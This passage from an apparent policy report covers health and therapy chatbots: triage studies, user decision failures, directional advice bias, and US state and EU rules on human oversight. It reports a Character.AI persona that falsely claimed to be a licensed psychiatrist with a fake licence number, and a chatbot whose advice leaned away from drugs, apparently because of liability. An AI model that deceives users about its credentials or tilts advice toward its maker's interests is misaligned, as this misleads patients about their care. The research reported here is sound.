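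Small differences in wording can separate a wellness product from a medical device. Suppose one app displays, "Walking for half an hour a day, as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help you live well with high blood pressure," and another displays, "Walk for half an hour a day to treat your high blood pressure." The user does the same thing and runs the same small risk with either app, but if each message reflects how the maker presents its app, the first is probably a wellness product and the second a medical device.

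This test works fairly well for an app with one purpose, but a general chatbot can serve almost any purpose. If a user types that her blood pressure is 165 over 100 and asks what to do, the reply may resemble the second message, even if the company has never mentioned blood pressure or claimed to treat anything. ChatGPT Health is a harder case, because advice on how urgently to see a doctor about particular symptoms looks much more like part of diagnosis than like encouragement to walk. Yet the public record shows no FDA review of it. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that such products may need safety evaluation before sale, as devices do. State bans on posing as a licensed professional don't close this gap, because they govern what the chatbot claims to be.

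### Good answers, poor decisions

Users can fail to reach the right answer even when the model is able to produce it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Oxford with 1,298 UK adults. Each participant read a description of a medical problem and imagined having it at home. They then chose one of five responses, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had agreed on the correct response for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

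The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website such as that of the National Health Service (NHS).

Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the correct response in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the correct response in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing the correct response and worse at naming a condition.

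Users and models both failed to pass on some information to each other. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the relevant information. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which made narrow answers more likely. As a result, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations.

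Even more information was lost between the models' replies and the users' final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. Users had to choose among these, and their final lists were hardly more accurate than the models' suggestions. A doctor would normally ask further questions to narrow the list and then tell the patient which possibility mattered.

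Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The model advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

All three models have been superseded since Bean and colleagues collected the conversations between August and October 2024, and newer models may well generate better questions. Participants were also imagining their symptoms, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or read the reply less calmly. But a better model would not automatically solve the problem, because these models already identified the conditions well. Their advice on urgency was not as good, and even if every user had described everything and followed the advice exactly, more than four in ten would have chosen the wrong response.

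The study also casts doubt on the popular practice of testing chatbots with simulated patients. When the researchers replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, it chose the correct response in 57.3% of cases, and its results did not reliably predict which scenarios real people would find difficult. Grow Therapy tests its coach partly on simulated clients, which may describe their problems more clearly than real clients do.

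### Triage tests of newer products

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health soon after its launch. They wrote 60 case descriptions and varied details such as the patient's race or a relative's reassurance, collecting 960 responses. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

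In clear emergencies, the chatbot recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%). When the patient could clearly stay home safely, it recommended seeing a doctor in 83 of 128 responses (64.8%) but never recommended the emergency department.

The first figure rests on only four case descriptions and two illnesses. One was diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. The other, which accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, was an asthma attack that had not responded to four uses of an inhaler. In a supplementary test of textbook emergencies, such as stroke and anaphylaxis, ChatGPT Health made no such error in 128 responses. The results suggest that it recognises well-known emergencies but has trouble with patients who are still fairly well and may soon get worse.

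Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, questioned how much of the result came from the original test's format, which required a single-letter answer and forbade follow-up questions. They gave the same 60 cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and varied the wording of the case and the form of the answer. The results for the four emergency cases were as follows.

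| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Rated less urgent than an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, under the original test's rules | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter | 21% |

In the rewritten cases, every free-text answer scored as an error still advised the patient to seek care promptly. For the asthma attack, the models typically recommended going to an urgent care centre or emergency department within hours. The four-level scale has no option for "today", so the scorers recorded this advice as 24 to 48 hours. Many answers also gave conditional advice, such as going to the emergency department if blood glucose was above a certain level.

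This is a good reason not to quote 51.6% as the rate at which ChatGPT Health misses emergencies. It does not show that the product is safe, since Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test it because OpenAI did not offer it in their region. A conditional answer is safe only if the patient can meet the condition. Someone without a glucose meter needs to notice the part of the reply that tells her to go anyway, and the Oxford participants often missed the important part of a reply. Newer models have replaced most of the six, so the finding that format affects the results is likely to remain relevant longer than the percentages.

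The crisis banner's inconsistency is harder to explain by format. Ramaswamy and colleagues described a 27-year-old man who had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health displayed a link to a suicide helpline in all 16 responses when the description included only his symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood test results. Normal results do not make an overdose less likely. A service that invites people to connect their medical records should be especially careful about this fault, because the extra data seems to have led ChatGPT Health to miss the danger.

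Smaller tests suggest that chatbots more often err towards caution. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini both recognised all five emergencies in November 2025, while the NHS's online symptom checker referred one of them, a dangerous eye condition, to a telephone nurse. Both chatbots overrated the urgency of a kidney infection. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that GPT-5, which is no longer OpenAI's newest model, missed none of 28 psychiatric emergencies but chose the right level of urgency in only 45.5% of all cases. With only 28 emergencies tested, the true rate of missed emergencies could still be as high as about 12%.

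### Advice that leans one way

Triage tests measure whether individual answers are right. A chatbot can also push many patients slightly in the same direction, which only a large experiment can detect. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment, run at a public hospital in Sichuan, China, in June and early July 2025. When patients booked an appointment online with certain doctors, the researchers randomly gave half of them a link to a health chatbot. The analysis covered 11,666 completed visits to these doctors.

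The chatbot came from a start-up that had adapted a widely used general model, which the paper does not name. When it mentioned antibiotics, it added a caution 87.6% of the time, but it recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Six other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were also more cautious about drugs than about tests when the researchers gave them the patients' opening messages.

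Chen and colleagues attribute this largely to liability. A company may be sued if its chatbot recommends a drug that harms someone, whereas the patient or the health system pays for an unnecessary test. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. A cautious doctor might also say more about the risks of antibiotics than about those of a blood test.

Patients who received the link were 4.6 percentage points less likely to leave with a prescription (the average was 87%) and 2.7 points more likely to have a test (the average was 23%). Only 17% of them had used the chatbot. If the link affected only those who used the chatbot, using it reduced the chance of a prescription by 27 points and raised the chance of a test by 16. These effects are very large for conversations that averaged little more than one question and one answer, so the estimates for users warrant more caution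 than the estimates for everyone who got the link.

Fewer prescriptions may have been an improvement, because overprescribing is common in China, but some patients may have gone without a drug they needed. Patients with the link were slightly less likely to return within two weeks, perhaps because they had recovered or gone elsewhere. Only 13% of patients responded to the survey, in which those with access reported less satisfaction and less intention to follow the doctor's advice.

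Every patient in the analysis saw a doctor, who could disagree with the chatbot. The changes were concentrated among doctors who said they welcomed patients' own research, so doctors acted as a filter that people lack when they ask a chatbot instead. OpenAI says about 230 million people discuss their health with ChatGPT each week. With so many users, even a slight bias in its advice could change how many people take their antibiotics or ask for a scan.

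### Questions about diabetes

People with a long-term illness ask chatbots different questions from people with a new symptom. *Between Knowledge and Care* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) collected 784 questions that 21 people with type 2 diabetes in northern China remembered asking AI tools. Seven doctors, five of them endocrinologists, helped choose 66 of these questions and gave four models' answers scores out of 120 for accuracy, safety, clarity, completeness and practical usefulness.

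GPT-4-turbo averaged 103, DeepSeek-R1 98, ERNIE Bot 4.5 88 and Kimi K2 86. All four are older models, so their ranking is of little use for judging today's products. The differences between types of question may persist in newer models. Across the four models, answers about basic facts averaged 99 and answers about diet 97, but guidance on medication averaged 88.

The doctors' examples are more informative than the scores. One doctor recalled an answer that listed the side effects of metformin, a common diabetes drug, but played down the need to stop it before a scan with contrast dye. Another said that Kimi's answer on low blood glucose left out when to eat sugar and when to call for help. A patient could see nothing wrong with either answer because the advice it did include was sound. The researchers call this the "fluency illusion", in which polished language gives advice more authority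 than its content deserves.

The study measured doctors' opinions of single answers and did not track what patients did with them. It still helps show that ChatGPT users lack what UpDoc's patients have, a dosing rule that their clinicians approve in advance. One doctor in the study was happy for patients to bring AI printouts to the clinic but could not accept a chatbot telling a patient to change her insulin dose.

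### A case of bromide poisoning

In 2025 three doctors in Seattle published *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*. A man of 60 had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. He came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and soon began to hallucinate. His blood contained about 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the upper limit of the normal range. He spent three weeks in hospital.

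The doctors never saw his conversation, but judged from the dates that he had probably used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, both long superseded. When they asked GPT-3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide. It also included a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride in some cleaning products, so the answer, like Tessa's calorie advice, made sense for a different user.

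The case shows that this kind of harm can happen, but not how often it happens or how many people got useful advice in the same months. Without the conversation, it is unclear whether ChatGPT recommended eating bromide or named it in some other context. The man might have reached the same conclusion from a web search. The case also does not show how a current model would answer.

Responsibility is even less clear than in Utah. No doctor had taken him on as a patient, so he would have nobody to sue for malpractice. If he tried a product liability claim, the company would reply that it had never offered the product for medical use. He would also need a record of the conversation as evidence, and he had no agreement like Doctronic's to guarantee one.

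### False reassurance, needless alarm and no care at all

Whether a chatbot's mistakes are acceptable depends partly on what its users would do without it. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people ask a chatbot about a new symptom. Ten have an emergency and 600 don't need a doctor. If the chatbot underrates two of the emergencies and tells 65% of the 600 to see a doctor, it falsely reassures two people and sends 390 to unnecessary appointments.

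If four of the ten would have stayed at home without the chatbot, it has helped two of them on balance. If only one would have stayed at home, it has done harm. The same error rate can therefore be good for people with nobody to ask and bad for people who would otherwise have called a nurse.

The 390 needless appointments can also cause harm, though it is easier to overlook because it isn't fatal. An uninsured patient may have to pay for the visit herself and then ignore the next warning. If many people follow such advice, other patients also wait longer for care.

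The Oxford study comes closest to comparing chatbots with what people would otherwise use. People with a chatbot chose the right response about as often as people with a search engine or the NHS website, and both groups tended to underestimate how serious the problem was. The 2024 models did not improve people's choices in a country with a good free website and a free telephone line. But the study had no group that had to decide without help, and it did not look separately at people who couldn't afford a doctor.

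*Solidarity or Segregation?*, a commentary on ChatGPT Health, predicts that such people will fare worst because a warm, fluent reply may persuade them that the chatbot can adequately replace care. The prediction is plausible, particularly given the asthma results, but a chatbot might also persuade some of them to go to hospital in time. Researchers could test this by randomly offering a chatbot to uninsured adults, much as the Sichuan hospital did with its patients, and comparing late admissions and deaths as well as the number of visits.

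Developers could reduce one risk without waiting for that trial. Advice to "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours" is little help to someone without one. A chatbot could ask whether the user can get an appointment and, if not, tell her where the nearest low-cost clinic is and which symptoms need immediate care. In the United States, it could add that an emergency department must examine her, and stabilise her if it finds an emergency, even if she cannot pay.

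## Illinois and the European Union: laws on human oversight

Illinois and the European Union both require human oversight by law. Illinois bars therapists from letting AI have any therapeutic communication with their clients, even under supervision. The European Union does allow AI to treat patients if the product meets medical device rules and people can monitor and stop it.

### What the Illinois Act allows

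The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* took effect on 1 August 2025. Its first main rule bars anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public in Illinois, through AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act's broad definition of therapy covers any service provided to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health.

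The second rule limits what licensed professionals, such as psychologists, social workers and counsellors, may do with AI. They may use it for administrative tasks like scheduling and billing, and for supporting tasks like keeping therapy notes or finding referrals. They remain fully responsible for whatever the AI produces. They may not allow AI to:

- make independent therapeutic decisions
- interact directly with clients in any form of therapeutic communication
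- generate recommendations or treatment plans without the professional's review and approval
- detect emotions or mental states

A psychologist can therefore have AI draft a treatment plan for panic disorder, correct the draft and use it. It is less clear whether she can do the same with a message to a client. If she reads the message and sends it herself, the AI has not interacted with the client directly. But the Act excludes therapeutic communication from the supporting tasks it permits, and the only drafting it mentions concerns logistics, so a cautious psychologist would write the message herself.

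The National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* points out that the ban on detecting emotions has no exception for output that a clinician reviews. The ban could therefore cover safety software such as Grow Therapy's system, which scans clients' messages for suicidal thoughts, because an intention to die is plausibly a mental state. A therapist in Illinois who used AI to flag such messages might break the law, even though flagging them could save a client's life. The regulator could read the ban more narrowly, but the Act provides no definition to guide it.

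The consent rule applies only when AI provides supporting services and the session is recorded or transcribed. The therapist must tell the client in writing about the use of AI and its purpose, and the client must agree in writing. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent, and the client can withdraw consent later.

The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support from people with lived experience, and self-help or educational material that is available to the public and does not purport to offer therapy. Its list of licensed professionals ends with anyone else the state authorises to provide therapy, "except for a physician", so the four limits on AI do not seem to apply to psychiatrists. Read literally, though, the first rule would also bar psychiatrists from offering therapy at all, which legislators almost certainly did not intend.

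### A scripted app and a generative therapist

An app with 20 fixed lessons on worry, all written by psychologists, could still be illegal even though it uses no generative AI, because the first rule covers therapy delivered by any means. If the company selling it advertises a course in managing worry, the app is probably exempt as self-help. If the company advertises the same lessons as a treatment for anxiety disorder, the exemption no longer applies, and the app may break the rule because no licensed professional conducts the lessons. The company might argue that a fixed lesson is a product and not a "service", a word the Act does not define.

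A prescription app like Rejoyn is a harder case. The FDA cleared it to treat depression, so its maker cannot easily call it education, and the Act does not exempt FDA-cleared software. The prescriber may well be a physician, who is not a licensed professional under the Act. Illinois probably did not mean to ban lessons that a psychiatrist prescribes, but the Act could be read as banning them.

If the company sells a generative chatbot that conducts CBT, as Therabot does, offering it as therapy without a clinician breaks the first rule. Putting psychologists on the loop to supervise the conversations, as Limbic does for Unpacked, would not be enough in Illinois, because the psychologists would be letting AI communicate therapeutically with their clients. Limbic's place in the FDA's TEMPO pilot would probably not help either, since the pilot relaxes only federal requirements.

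How the Act applies is least clear if the company sells the same chatbot as a "companion for hard days". The conversations might still count as a service that improves mental health, and a chatbot that responds to someone's grief is not obviously self-help "material". But the Act's definition of therapeutic communication covers only a clinical or professional setting, which may exclude a companion on someone's phone.

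Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, raised this problem in the Daily Herald's *Illinois bans AI therapy as some states begin to scrutinize chatbots*. He asked whether a company could comply by putting a disclaimer on its website. Mario Treto Jr., who heads the Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation, declined to discuss specific examples and said he would look at "the letter of the law".

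### Enforcement and its side effects

Treto's department investigates complaints and, after a hearing, can impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The Act does not define what counts as one violation. For an unlawful chatbot with 200 users in Illinois, the maximum penalty would be $2 million if each user counts separately, or $10,000 if the whole service counts as one violation.

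An injured client receives none of that money. The Act gives individuals no right to sue, according to *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), an app maker's survey of the statutes. The client would have to rely on the same uncertain malpractice and product liability claims as a Doctronic patient.

There appear to be no public reports of a fine or order under the Act as of October 2026, though the department's disciplinary records might contain one. Relying on complaints weakens enforcement, because a user who feels understood by a flattering chatbot is unlikely to report it and nobody else sees the conversation.

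Some companies have withdrawn anyway. Grow does not offer its coach in Illinois, and Particle.news' *Illinois Launches Complaint-Based Enforcement of AI Therapy Ban* reports that the therapy chatbot Ash blocked users there while its maker waited for clarity. Particle.news is a news aggregator, so its report is weak evidence of lost access, and it does not show how many people lost a service that was helping them.

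Pennsylvania has been more aggressive without a special law. In May 2026, according to Mondaq's *Character Flaw*, the state sued the company behind Character.AI, a platform where users create chatbot characters. An investigator had talked to a character called Emilie, which claimed to be a psychiatrist licensed in Pennsylvania and gave an invalid licence number. The state relied on its ordinary ban on practising medicine without a licence. That ban is a strong basis for action against a chatbot that claims to be a doctor, but less useful against one that gives the same advice without the claim.

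The best argument for the Illinois ban is that it doesn't require anyone to measure rare failures, which a state licensing department is poorly equipped to do. The department's *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (IDFPR, 2025) describes the law as protecting patients from unregulated AI. The ban would have stopped a company from offering a version of the Tessa chatbot with generated replies as therapy, however well it performed on average.

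People denied a therapy chatbot may not go to a therapist instead. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told the Daily Herald that she saw no way to stop people from using chatbots for emotional support. The ban may move some of them from a product with crisis alerts and clinicians who read conversations to a general chatbot with neither. It also rewards companies for removing the word "therapy" from their advertising without changing the software. Rinehart (2025), in *Illinois Bans AI Therapy. Questions about Enforcement Remain*, likens the law to a sign that only humans need apply for therapy jobs. That is a little unfair, because the law has a real safety purpose, but it also protects therapists from a cheaper competitor.

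### Nevada, Utah and California

Nevada and Utah passed their laws a little earlier. Moen's survey gives their dates, penalties and main duties.

| | Illinois | Nevada | Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 August 2025 | 1 July 2025 | 7 May 2025 |
| Generative therapy chatbot for the public | Banned unless a licensed professional conducts the therapy | Banned if "specifically programmed" for mental health care | Allowed, with conditions |
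| Enforced by | Professional licensing department | Public health division | Consumer protection division |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $10,000 | $15,000 | $2,500 |

Nevada bans AI companies from stating or implying that their system is a therapist, psychiatrist or doctor. They also may not offer a system "specifically programmed" to do work that would count as professional mental health care if a human did it. According to the National Law Review, therapists may generally use AI only for administrative tasks, which is stricter than in Illinois.

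The words "specifically programmed" in the law perversely discourage work that might make conversations with chatbots about mental health safer. Therabot's developers spent years writing therapeutic dialogues and instructions for crises, so their chatbot clearly falls under the ban. A general chatbot that nobody prepared for therapy probably does not, even if a user tells it about her depression every night.

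Utah allows mental health chatbots, but they must disclose that they are AI before the first use, when a user returns after seven days away, and whenever a user asks. The company may not sell or share users' messages or health information, or use their messages to target advertisements. If it files a safety policy with the state, it gains an affirmative defence, which lets it avoid liability by proving that it met the defence's conditions.

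These duties address real problems, since a person who tells a chatbot about her drinking should not then see advertisements for wine. But they do little to prevent bad advice. Telling Tessa's users that they were talking to a chatbot, for example, would not have helped, because they already knew. The incentive to file a safety policy could help more, if the state checks that the policies are adequate.

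California's AB 489, signed in October 2025, bans terms, phrases and design elements that imply that care from an AI system comes from a licensed professional, as Chen and colleagues explain in their paper on the Sichuan hospital. Licensing boards can investigate and penalise violations. A chatbot called Dr Anna with a stethoscope in its logo would probably break this law, though the same chatbot could give identical advice under a plain name without breaking it.

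California went further in September 2026 with AB 1979, but did not ban AI therapy. According to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), the law takes effect in January 2027 and requires health facilities, clinics and physicians to take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed provider exercises independent judgement whenever AI informs a patient's care. They may not use AI alone to perform clinical functions reserved for licensed professionals. Companies that offer consumers a "health care chatbot" must also keep users' information as confidential as a healthcare provider would.

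California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 903, which would have required clinicians to approve AI's treatment decisions, diagnoses and triage. It would also have banned AI from conducting psychotherapy unless the FDA had cleared the product. That exception would have given companies a route to market that Illinois does not offer. Newsom objected that the bill was too broad and would have required clinicians to directly approve even routine screening decisions. The bill's author plans to reintroduce it.

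A second vetoed bill, AB 2575, would have barred developers from arguing that a clinician's failure to override an AI's bad advice was the real cause of the harm. After the veto, clinicians who supervise software in California still risk taking the blame for its mistakes, including those they had little time to notice.

### The federal effort to override state laws

The Trump administration wants fewer state rules on AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which calls for a "minimally burdensome" national framework and directs the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

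An executive order cannot repeal a state law. That would take an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation that conflicts with the state law, or a court ruling. As of late October 2026, the United States had no federal statute on AI therapy, according to Moen, and the Illinois, Nevada and Utah laws were in force.

States have kept legislating since the federal order. Rhode Island and Vermont adopted laws close to the Illinois model in June 2026, and Maine has a similar law, according to the National Law Review. Colorado will prohibit health plans from paying for AI psychotherapy. More state bills will probably follow in 2027, according to the National Law Review. A company selling a therapy chatbot nationally therefore has to plan for rules that differ by state, and the federal order gives it little protection if it ignores them.

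### How the European Union classes therapeutic software

The EU has no general ban on AI therapy. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software is a medical device if the manufacturer intends it for purposes such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. The US applies a similar test of intended use. The regulation classifies most medical software by how much harm a wrong decision could cause.

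| Class | Software it covers | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|---|
| III | Informs diagnostic or treatment decisions that could cause death or irreversible deterioration | Notified body |
| IIb | Informs decisions that could cause serious deterioration or lead to surgery | Notified body |
| IIa | Informs other diagnostic or treatment decisions | Notified body |
| I | Other medical software, with exceptions for monitoring the body | Usually the manufacturer itself |

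A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state designates to assess products. In practice, the classes differ mainly in whether a notified body is involved, because the maker of a class I app can usually declare on its own responsibility that the app meets the rules.

The app with 20 lessons on worry would be a device if its maker offered it as a treatment for anxiety disorder, but not if the maker offered it only for general wellbeing. As a device, its class would be open to argument because a lesson delivers treatment without obviously informing anyone's decision about treatment, and the maker would naturally prefer class I.

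A generative AI therapist that assesses the patient and chooses the next exercise is more likely to fall into a higher class. It makes or informs treatment decisions throughout the conversation, which suggests class IIa at least. A notified body might insist on IIb or III because a bad reply to a suicidal patient could contribute to the patient's death.

The class also determines whether the stricter parts of the EU's AI Act apply. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires a notified body to assess the device. AI in class IIa or above normally counts as high-risk, while AI in a self-declared class I app normally does not. The Act would not apply to the fixed lessons, which involve no AI. The high-risk duties would not apply to a wellness chatbot either, but its maker would still have to ensure that people know they are talking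 to AI, a requirement similar to Utah's.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that match its risks, its autonomy and its setting. The people in charge of oversight must be able to do the following:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
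- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely

A separate article requires the organisation using the system to give this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 does not require a clinician to approve each output. If a clinic in Munich offered 300 patients a certified generative therapy chatbot, it could well comply by having a psychologist who knows the chatbot's weaknesses, sees its alerts, and can change a patient's programme or switch the chatbot off. She would not have to read replies before patients did, but under the same arrangement in Illinois she would be breaking the law.

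For AI that identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. It does not require such approval for AI that gives medical advice.

This flexibility is sensible, because a chatbot that helps with sleep needs less supervision than one that treats severe depression. But Article 14 doesn't limit how many patients one person may oversee or how long she may take to answer an alert. The power to reverse an output is also of little use when the output is a message that someone has already read at two in the morning. Awareness of automation bias may not prevent it, since the trained doctors in Pakistan were still less accurate when ChatGPT's advice was wrong.

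Article 14 is vaguest about apps that people download for themselves. The AI Act places duties on organisations that use AI professionally, but not on a person who uses an app at home. If no clinic is involved, the manufacturer must either employ someone to oversee the conversations or design the app so that the patient can oversee them. A patient can close the app, but someone in a mental health crisis will find it hard to notice that its advice is wrong.

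The AI Act's high-risk duties for medical devices were due to apply from 2 August 2027. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It also moved the duties for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, to 2 December 2027. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where the high-risk duties do not apply directly, so Article 14 may eventually reach therapeutic software only through device law.

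### Unapproved apps on the European market

The Medical Device Regulation already applies, but its approval requirement protects patients only if someone removes unapproved products from the market. Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert (2025), in *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market*, searched app stores and the web in November 2024 for health applications based on language models. They list 16 that were on the market or close to it, and none had approval as a medical device in the EU or the United States. The list is only a selection, and some entries, such as a tool for writing clinical notes, may not need approval. But several offered the public diagnoses or treatment advice.

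Health Tracker: BP Monitor, an app from a company in Hong Kong, had an estimated five million downloads. On several dates in 2023 and 2024, it was among the 50 most popular free health and fitness apps in the Google Play store in each of the EU's five largest countries. It recorded blood pressure and had an "AI Doctor" that ran on GPT-4. Users could choose a cartoon specialist, such as a cardiologist, and paid for each message with credits.

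Freyer and colleagues told the AI Doctor about shortness of breath, chest pain and nausea after a long-haul flight. These can be signs of a blood clot in the lungs, which needs emergency treatment. The AI Doctor suggested jet lag and recommended rest, fluids and light exercise. When another test message described chest pain that got worse on the stairs, the AI Doctor recommended a cardiologist appointment. Two physicians judged that it should have advised immediate medical attention in both cases.

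Three test conversations are too few to show how often the app gave bad advice, and GPT-4 is now an old model, but the legal argument doesn't depend on the failure rate. The app opened with a disclaimer that it was no substitute for professional advice, then introduced itself as a specialist and proposed diagnoses. Freyer and colleagues conclude that it had a medical purpose despite the disclaimer, and so needed approval. As of January 2025, they had found no evidence that regulators in the EU or the United States had enforced the law against any such application.

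Without enforcement, device law puts honest companies at a disadvantage. A manufacturer that seeks certification pays for clinical evidence and waits for a notified body, while a competitor can publish an unapproved app in the meantime. Generative products are also difficult to certify because their output varies and nobody can fully explain it. Critics argue that the current rules slow down software that changes quickly and drive developers to less regulated countries. Patients also lose out if a chatbot that could have helped them stays off the market.

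European device law takes a better approach than the Illinois ban because it lets a company show with evidence that its chatbot is safe enough for a particular use. A chatbot that meets this standard can reach people who have no therapist.

Freyer and colleagues want regulators to use their existing powers now and to create faster routes for responsible developers. They suggest, for example, a voluntary pathway that would let manufacturers choose rules better suited to software than the standard ones. They also want a health professional to make the final clinical decision, which is a stricter requirement than Article 14. Gilbert has consulted for the symptom-checker company Ada Health and holds share options in it, so he may gain if regulators act against unapproved competitors. His financial interest doesn't weaken the argument about an app that mistakes a possible blood clot for jet lag.

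App stores are probably the quickest place to act. Freyer and colleagues argue that the stores already have a legal duty to keep unsafe medical apps from the public. Before listing an app that promises a diagnosis or therapy, a store could ask for the notified body's certificate or, for class I, the manufacturer's declaration that the app meets the rules. A store employee could check for the document within minutes, even though they could not judge whether the app's advice was safe.

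## The FDA's proposed risk scale and tests for generative AI devices

Illinois does not allow AI therapy, but regulators that do must decide how to test it. In November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about a hypothetical prescription chatbot that treats depression. Nine months later the agency published a discussion paper with a risk scale for generative AI devices and a set of possible tests. Neither the scale nor the tests are FDA policy.

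### A hypothetical therapist on prescription

The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes a scenario in which a patient with major depression is sometimes tearful because of growing stress. He has consistently refused therapy but will try software, so his doctor prescribes a chatbot that imitates a human therapist, and he uses it alone at home. The chatbot is a standalone treatment for adults aged 22 and over who are not in therapy. That role goes well beyond Rejoyn's, whose label must warn that it is not a standalone therapy.

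The committee thought such a chatbot could bring therapy to more people sooner, especially in rural areas. It also worried that the chatbot might invent advice, encourage overuse or miss a cue a human therapist would notice.

According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the committee wanted trials to use a stronger comparison than a waiting list. It also wanted companies to measure patients' daily functioning as well as their PHQ-9 scores, and how often the software misses a safety event. Grow Therapy has not published this miss rate for its coach, and the rate cannot be determined from Limbic's F1 score.

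The committee expected clinicians to look for other causes of the symptoms, such as substance use or a metabolic illness, before prescribing the chatbot, and to agree with the patient on a plan in case he gets worse. Afterwards, the prescriber should be able to see how the patient uses the chatbot. The company should watch for declining performance, excessive use and any shift away from the intended use, and give patients and clinicians a clear way to report harm.

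The label should state that the therapist is not human, who may prescribe the device, what it is for, how the company tested it and what to do in a crisis. Several members also wanted the label to name the foundation model. But Tom Maddox, a committee member, thought reminding users would not be enough to prevent automation bias, and that regulators might have to restrict what the software does. The patient in the scenario avoids therapy, and Diana Zuckerman, who heads the research group NCHR, told the hearing that such people are unlikely to heed warnings.

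Another committee member asked how to stop companies from satisfying a "human in the loop" rule with too few staff. Chase Chick, chief executive of Gray Sky AI, replied that regulations should require enough licensed professionals for the number of users, and hold those professionals accountable if they cannot keep up. The staffing rule is sensible and would answer a question that Limbic's public material leaves open. But it would be unfair to hold clinicians accountable for a caseload their employer sets unless they could refuse more patients.

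### How the advice changed with autonomy

The FDA then asked about over-the-counter versions of the chatbot. The committee considered all of them significantly riskier than the prescription version.

| Version | Committee's view | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| Over the counter, for people with a diagnosis of depression | Conceivable only for mild depression | Results as good as under supervision, a reliable check of the diagnosis, long-term safety data |
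| Diagnoses and treats depression by itself | Substantially greater risk | Close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses, extensive randomised trials, a way to stop or escalate when uncertain |
| Diagnoses and treats several conditions related to sadness | Highest risk | A very high standard of evidence, including biological or behavioural markers that researchers have validated |

Much of the added risk comes from diagnosis. Someone who feels low and exhausted may have an underactive thyroid, and a chatbot cannot do the blood test needed to check. The committee thought current AI could not reliably rule out other illnesses, judge severity or detect suicidal thoughts.

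For patients aged 21 and under, the committee wanted large paediatric trials and continuous clinician oversight, even if a doctor prescribed the chatbot. It was strongly uncomfortable with any over-the-counter or autonomous version for this age group.

Therabot's Nicholas Jacobson warned the committee against prescription-only rules and approval for one diagnosis at a time. He argued that patients often have several conditions and that many people already use unregulated general chatbots. He has a commercial interest in looser rules, but his point about general chatbots is hard to dismiss, because a prescription requirement makes a tested product harder to get than an untested chatbot.

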